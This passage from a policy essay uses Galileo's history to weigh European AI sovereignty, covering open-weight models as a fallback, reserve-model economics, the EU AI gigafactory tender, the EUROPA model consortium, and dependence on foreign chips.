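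Another approach is to avoid relying on a single supplier. *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty* (Shao, 2026) quotes Nigel Shadbolt, an adviser to the British government, describing sovereignty as "having the ability to make a choice". In June a company that could switch from Anthropic to OpenAI would have had little trouble. It would have had much more if Washington had restricted both, because a customer with three American suppliers still depends on one government.

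### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models protect users from being cut off in a way that satellite navigation cannot. A GPS receiver is useless once the satellites stop transmitting, but a company can download a model and keep running it on its own servers whatever the model's maker or a foreign government decides. Jindal says that such models do not match the frontier but that no directive can switch them off. Shamir says they are only months behind.

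Mensch objects that the makers of open-weight models still decide what the next version can do, what its licence allows and whether to publish it. The best open-weight models increasingly come from China, so Europe would be exchanging one dependence for another. The chips needed to run them also come largely from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. These are good objections to relying on open-weight models permanently, but they are weaker against using them to get through an interruption of weeks or months, because a government cannot recall copies or chips that Europeans already have.

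Foreign control may also weaken because of innovation, which Porteous and Kaplan expect to overtake blunt restrictions on AI as it overtook Selective Availability. They write that more than a dozen laboratories are not far behind the leaders. They do not regard Selective Availability as a failure, since it gave the military time to develop better protection.

The parallel helps Europe less than it first appears. Civilian engineers could correct a poor signal because they still received it. The Pentagon withheld the encrypted military code altogether, and that restriction was much harder to get around. The June order also withheld Fable 5, so European users could only have replaced it, and how well that works depends on how far the alternatives lag. Grimm believes the leading laboratories may pull further ahead by using their best models and their revenue to build the next ones, though he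 concedes this is uncertain.

Porteous and Kaplan propose eventually replacing blunt restrictions with targeted ones, such as checking identities and refusing service to particular users. Targeting could spare European hospitals and banks. It could also let Washington cut off foreigners without affecting American customers, who would then have little reason to complain.

The second premise therefore holds for work that needs the newest models, above all cyber defence, but it is weak for most other work as long as developers keep releasing good open-weight models.

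### Adding a signal and choosing a model

Galileo can be useful even if GPS is more accurate, because a receiver that handles both systems combines distance measurements from every satellite in view. Each Galileo satellite adds an equation to those described earlier, while the second system adds only one unknown, the difference between Galileo time and GPS time. From the second Galileo satellite onward, the extra measurements improve or check the position, and the phone's owner gives up nothing to get them.

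AI models cannot be combined as cheaply as satellite navigation signals. A company with a good model usually gains little by putting the same question to a worse one, and it pays for both answers. It therefore chooses one, and Shamir says it looks for the right capability at the right price for the task.

Grimm is more pessimistic about the market. In law, finance or competition between firms, a slightly better result can bring a much larger reward, so customers want the best model and "the second mover earns nothing". He notes that Mistral's reported revenue was less than one per cent of Anthropic's. But some customers move to weaker models. Huxiu reports that one customer replaced Mistral with the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, ran them on European servers and halved its costs.

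Both patterns can exist at once, with some buyers paying for the best model and others choosing the cheapest one that meets their needs. A European model could sell well to either group. But the third premise supposes a European model that may be neither the best nor the cheapest, which would find few buyers without help.

Governments could help by buying European AI themselves. Verdi proposes that European technology support public administration and defence while farming, education and tourism keep using American products. Galileo's Public Regulated Service is similar in that it does not compete for users among the general public. Grimm objects to "Buy European" rules that would oblige people to use worse models with more security flaws. New phones became no worse when the EU required them to support Galileo for emergency calls, because they kept GPS, whereas an office that has to replace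 a better model with a weaker one gets worse results in every task.

### How good a reserve would have to be

Europe could instead keep its own model as a backup. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues for a middle course between pursuing complete technological sovereignty, which she considers an illusion, and accepting vassalage. Verdi also favours a selective approach, with "just enough" capability concentrated where foreign governments could do the most harm. For AI, he suggests raising the EU's share of the world's compute to 5 per cent within two to five years and later to 10 per cent. That would let Europeans run some models locally and develop specialised ones for government, defence and critical industries.

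How much a reserve is worth depends on what people could use without it. Suppose that interruptions last *d* days a year on average and that the lost models are worth *V* a day to Europe. If a European reserve would preserve a share *q* of that value, and the alternatives people already have would preserve a share *f*, the reserve saves

d × V × (q − f)

a year. In June 2026 *f* was high for most users, because GPT-5.5 and older Claude models were still available. It would be much lower if Washington withdrew every American model, and lower still if Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs. The formula leaves out one benefit: a credible reserve might make a cutoff less tempting and so reduce *d*.

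Whether a model is "good enough" thus depends on the task. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that a gap of a few percentage points might not justify the cost of a race, and some experts would rather see Europe develop smaller, more efficient models. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, likewise wants the most useful models rather than the most powerful. This is sensible for translating documents or answering routine enquiries, where the previous year's model may be adequate.

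A reserve AI model also requires preparation from its users that Galileo did not. When Galileo failed in 2019, phones switched to other satellite systems automatically. An organisation that loses its AI model needs a replacement it has already tested, software that works with that replacement, and access to enough compute while many others are switching too. Regular use would be the surest way to keep all this working, but the organisation would then be using a weaker model in normal times.

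Cyber defence is the hardest case, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. Christakis and Shamir both reject the Finnish MEP Aura Salla's suggestion that Europe is better off without models like Mythos 5. In October 2026 Mistral said its new Large 4 model had reached "frontier" performance among open models in cyber defence and in coding by AI agents, Fortune reported. That claim compares Large 4 only with other open models, so a hospital or power company deciding whether it could replace Mythos 5 would need a direct comparison of the two.

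## What Galileo's record warns about European AI and compute programmes

Two EU programmes are now testing the fourth premise, that Europe can deliver. The EU is looking for companies to build AI gigafactories, very large data centres that will sell part of their computing time to public bodies. It has also chosen a consortium to train a European AI model.

### Seven data centres and one model

When Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, the plan was a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, according to a press release that the Georgian news site Commersant reprinted. By July 2026 the plan had grown to about seven. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Private investors would therefore pay about two-thirds of the cost, the same share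 that ministers set in 2002 for Galileo's deployment.

The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, manages the tender. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes of site. The amounts below are per site, and national governments must at least match them.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
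| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Most EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |

The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A newer chip counts as more than one unit, so a site may need far fewer than 100,000 actual chips. By the same measure, JUPITER, the supercomputer behind the EU's most powerful existing "AI factory", has about 24,000 units. A medium gigafactory could therefore open with roughly the computing power of a machine Europe already has. Growth beyond that depends on money the EU has not yet secured, since €4 billion of its planned €5 billion must come from the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

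The timetable has already slipped. The European Commission planned to open the call in the first quarter of 2026, but it opened on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone proves little, because bidders often wait until the last days. The next postponement is more significant, because it was meant to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. On 5 November the organisers gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, but kept the December deadline for the large sites (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

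EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts the selection in early 2027 and allows another 18 months before operations begin, so the first gigafactory would open in the second half of 2028.

The locations are still undecided. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish location they have yet to choose. Portugal is preparing a bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026).

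The model comes from a separate competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission launched in February 2026. On 19 June, a week after the American order against Anthropic's models, the Commission selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages. The competition's target was more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) associates that size with the world's most advanced systems. But size is a weak guide to ability, which also depends on the training data, the methods and the amount of compute, so EUROPA could meet the target and still finish well behind the frontier.

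### Four conditions for cooperation

In *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, University of Louvain researcher Patricia Nouveau (2026) examines how far the Airbus model can be applied to other joint European projects. She compares Airbus with Galileo, the computer venture Unidata and the cloud and data project Gaia-X, and treats IRIS², the EU's planned communications satellites, as a recent extension of Galileo. She identifies four factors that strongly influence whether such projects succeed. The factors come from too few cases to predict a project's outcome, but they are useful for finding its weak points.

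Cooperation is hard to sustain when governments or companies have good alternatives. Washington had ruled out sharing control of GPS, so a government that wanted a say over satellite navigation had little choice but to back a European system. AI offers many more alternatives. Nvidia alone has announced plans for 20 AI data centres in Europe, five of them gigafactories, according to *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a report for the think tank CEPS. The alternatives are even stronger for models, because a ministry can already buy an American one or download a Chinese one.

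Cooperation also works better when the partners bring different skills. Galileo's bidders were largely competitors who had merged their offers, and their governments fought over the work. The Nordic-Baltic group looks better here, with Nokia supplying the network between the sites, although Nscale and Verda both provide platforms for training and running models. Model developers have less work to divide because a training run needs a single design, and they want the same researchers, chips and customers. Putting one company in charge of EUROPA may help, but Mistral and other European developers will still compete with it.

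Nouveau's third factor is the power of governments to shape demand, which is much greater where they are large buyers themselves than in consumer and business markets. EU law could require new phones to support Galileo because the extra signal cost users almost nothing. Governments can buy computing time in bulk and choose a European model for their own offices, but they have little influence over which model a law firm or a software company prefers.

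The last factor is fair return, the belief that each participant gets a reasonable share of the benefits for what it contributes. Dividing Galileo's work among countries kept governments' support, but it also delayed the system and raised its cost. Gigafactories invite the same bargaining because each has to be built in a particular place. A model that anyone can download avoids this problem, and covering all 24 official EU languages gives every country something. However, a government can use an open model without having paid for it, which weakens its reason to pay for the next one.

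Nouveau also warns that strategic autonomy and commercial success do not automatically reinforce each other. The gigafactories' financing depends on having both.

### If the customers do not come

The gigafactory contracts handle the risk that paying customers do not come better than Galileo's concession did. The companies pay to build and run the site, and public bodies buy computing time at a price agreed in advance. The public payments start only when the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they continue for five years. Governments are also committing to be customers before construction, which several refused to do for Galileo.

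Most of the market risk stays with the companies. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost €4 billion to €5 billion or more, and limits the EU's contribution to 17 per cent of the investment in computing equipment. Even if a site cost €5 billion and all of it went on such equipment, the EU would buy at most €850 million of computing time. If governments only matched that, public purchases would total €1.7 billion, or 34 per cent of the cost. Other customers would have to cover the remaining €3.3 billion, plus running costs and any profit.

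In *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, written for the think tank CEPA, Christopher Cytera (2026) doubts that gigafactories will attract enough paying users. Cytera supports wider access to compute but warns that a subsidised site without such users would mainly benefit American chip and software suppliers. An empty gigafactory seems unlikely at present, because American laboratories are short of compute and nobody offers it free the way the United States offers GPS. But demand could be weaker by the early 2030s, when the operators will still be recovering their investment.

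The more likely problem is that the sites fill up with American workloads. The rules allow large American cloud companies to be "anchor customers", whose long contracts make a site easier to finance. Open Future points out that the programme is supposed to reduce these companies' dominance. The services they sell from their part of a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. A repeat of the June order would also apply to American models there.

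EuroHPC JU chose to control the site rather than every service in it. A company under European control must lead each project, the operator must screen all users, including the cloud companies' own customers, and bidders must show how they will attract more European users over time. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband (2026), had asked in March for a stricter rule excluding any consortium in which non-European cloud providers hold a dominant position. The final terms bar these providers from leading projects but allow them to supply most of the revenue. That may be a reasonable compromise to get a site built, but only the capacity that European users control would be of much use in a cutoff.

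### Who decides and who gets a site

EuroHPC JU starts from a stronger position than Galileo's inexperienced joint undertaking. It has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories, smaller centres that give start-ups and researchers access to compute. Its job is also simpler, because it is buying a service and leaving the design to the companies. It signs the contracts on behalf of both the EU and the participating governments.

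Once a site is running, a Public Governance Body must approve major changes to its ownership, finances or purpose, as well as access for foreign customers who might raise security concerns. Officials protecting Europe's autonomy could therefore turn away a customer whose business the operator needs in order to repay its loans.

Independent experts will help rank the bids by quality, but a strong bid also needs a host government willing to pay. This is because each national government's money supports a site on its own territory. According to EuroHPC JU, a government with no winning site on its territory owes nothing, but may choose to support a site elsewhere. EuroHPC JU expects the gigafactories to be spread over at least seven countries.

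This is a milder form of fair return than Galileo's. Galileo was one system, so a late supplier in one country could delay all the others, whereas a gigafactory in Portugal can open even if one in Germany is late. The drawback is that the chips are spread out. At full size the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents between them, but no site would need more than 100,000. That suits many separate users but is less suitable for training a frontier model, which is easiest with all the chips close together. EuroHPC JU limits the dispersal by requiring every project to have at least 75,000 at one location.

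The smaller AI factories show what can happen when geography has too much influence on the choice of sites. Kyosovska and Renda examined the 13 that the EU had announced before October 2025, using data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most were outside Europe's leading AI regions, and only those in Sweden and Finland could expect energy prices comparable to American or Chinese ones. Distance from the leading regions matters less than electricity prices, because researchers can use a computer remotely. Expensive electricity would raise the price of every hour of computing, so the Nordic-Baltic bid has an advantage on this point.

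### What a delay costs

Galileo was still useful when it arrived eight years late because satellite navigation changes slowly. Satellite positioning worked much the same way in 2016 as in 2008, and Galileo's radio band was still reserved. The most advanced AI systems keep improving, so a European AI programme with a similar delay could be outdated by the time it is ready.

Suppose the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor *g* every year. A programme that can afford to match the frontier today, and then slips by *t* years, will need

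gᵗ

times as much money to match it on delivery. The think tank CFG, which proposed the "CERN for AI", has put the growth at 3.5 times a year. Two years' delay would then multiply the bill by 3.5², or about 12.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the growth rate. If costs multiply by 2.5 each year, the factor is about 6, and if they double each year, it is 4. The faster rate of 3.5 times a year cannot last indefinitely, because over a delay as long as Galileo's it would multiply the cost more than 22,000 times. But even the slower rates would raise costs by more than most public budgets could absorb. The medium gigafactories are already about seven months behind, counting the late opening of the call and the extended deadline. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of a frontier model would double in that time.

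A late project would still have some value. Better chips and methods keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, so a delayed European model could still do what its planners originally wanted, though it would be further behind the best models. Delay does less harm to a data centre, because its operator can buy the newest chips shortly before opening.

AI also requires much more money than satellite navigation. Budgets for Galileo and EGNOS come to about €22 billion up to the end of 2027, spread over more than two decades. EuroHPC JU estimates that the seven gigafactories would cost €28 billion to €35 billion. Anthropic's agreement to rent compute from xAI costs $15 billion a year, so one American company would spend more than Galileo's whole budget on a single contract in about two years. Stargate, the American data-centre project announced in 2025, has a planned budget of $500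 billion, roughly twenty times Galileo's. Europe could catch up with GPS because GPS was a finished system of known size, but its AI programmes would be trying to catch up with companies that raise their spending every year.

### Foreign chips and foreign rockets

Galileo's satellites needed Russian and American rockets to reach orbit, and the gigafactories will need foreign chips. Cytera writes that the processors can come only from American companies such as Nvidia and AMD, whose chips are made mainly in Taiwan and South Korea.

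Like satellites already in orbit, chips already delivered would keep working after an American export ban, so a ban would stop a gigafactory from growing before it stopped it from running. But chips age faster than satellites, and the second phase of every gigafactory requires tens of thousands more. Europe could also return to its own rocket once Ariane 6 was ready, but it has no comparable AI chip, and the tender only encourages bidders to introduce European hardware by the second phase. The software requirement is firmer, as bidders are expected to have a European-controlled system in operation within four years of opening.

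The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chip supplies. These may help with a shortage, but they offer little protection if the US government restricts what the three companies may export. Kyosovska and Renda recommend buying from several chipmakers, prioritising open-source designs, securing memory chips and investing in types of AI that do not need graphics processors.

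Cytera thinks trying to make everything in Europe would be a mistake. No country has a complete chip industry, and American designers depend on Dutch lithography machines and German optics. He would judge an investment by whether it makes Europe "harder to bypass". This is a better goal for the next decade than a European Nvidia, but it works by deterrence, so Europe would have to be willing to withhold its machines in a dispute. Doing so would hurt its own companies and cut the supply of chips it needs.

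### What public money has built before

Galileo's record is also encouraging, because the EU got the system built once it paid for everything itself and opened the contracts to competition. A data centre is in some ways easier to build, because it consists of buildings, power lines and equipment already on sale. EuroHPC JU's supercomputers show that European governments can buy such machines together and get them running.

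The gigafactories' financing is closer to the Galileo concession than to the publicly funded programme that replaced it, though the terms are better. Full public funding would cost about three times the planned €10 billion. It would avoid paying investors a profit, as it did with Galileo, but taxpayers would then own chips that lose value quickly and would bear all the risk of finding too few users. Private money makes more sense for the gigafactories than it did for Galileo because compute has paying customers and a navigation signal does not. Europe can probably deliver the data centres on these terms, but later than planned and with American companies among the main tenants.

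There is less reason for confidence about a frontier model. Galileo still costs money every year, and a model needs replacing much sooner than a satellite. Even if EUROPA reaches the frontier, it will need a successor within a year or so to stay there, and then another, each probably more expensive than the last.
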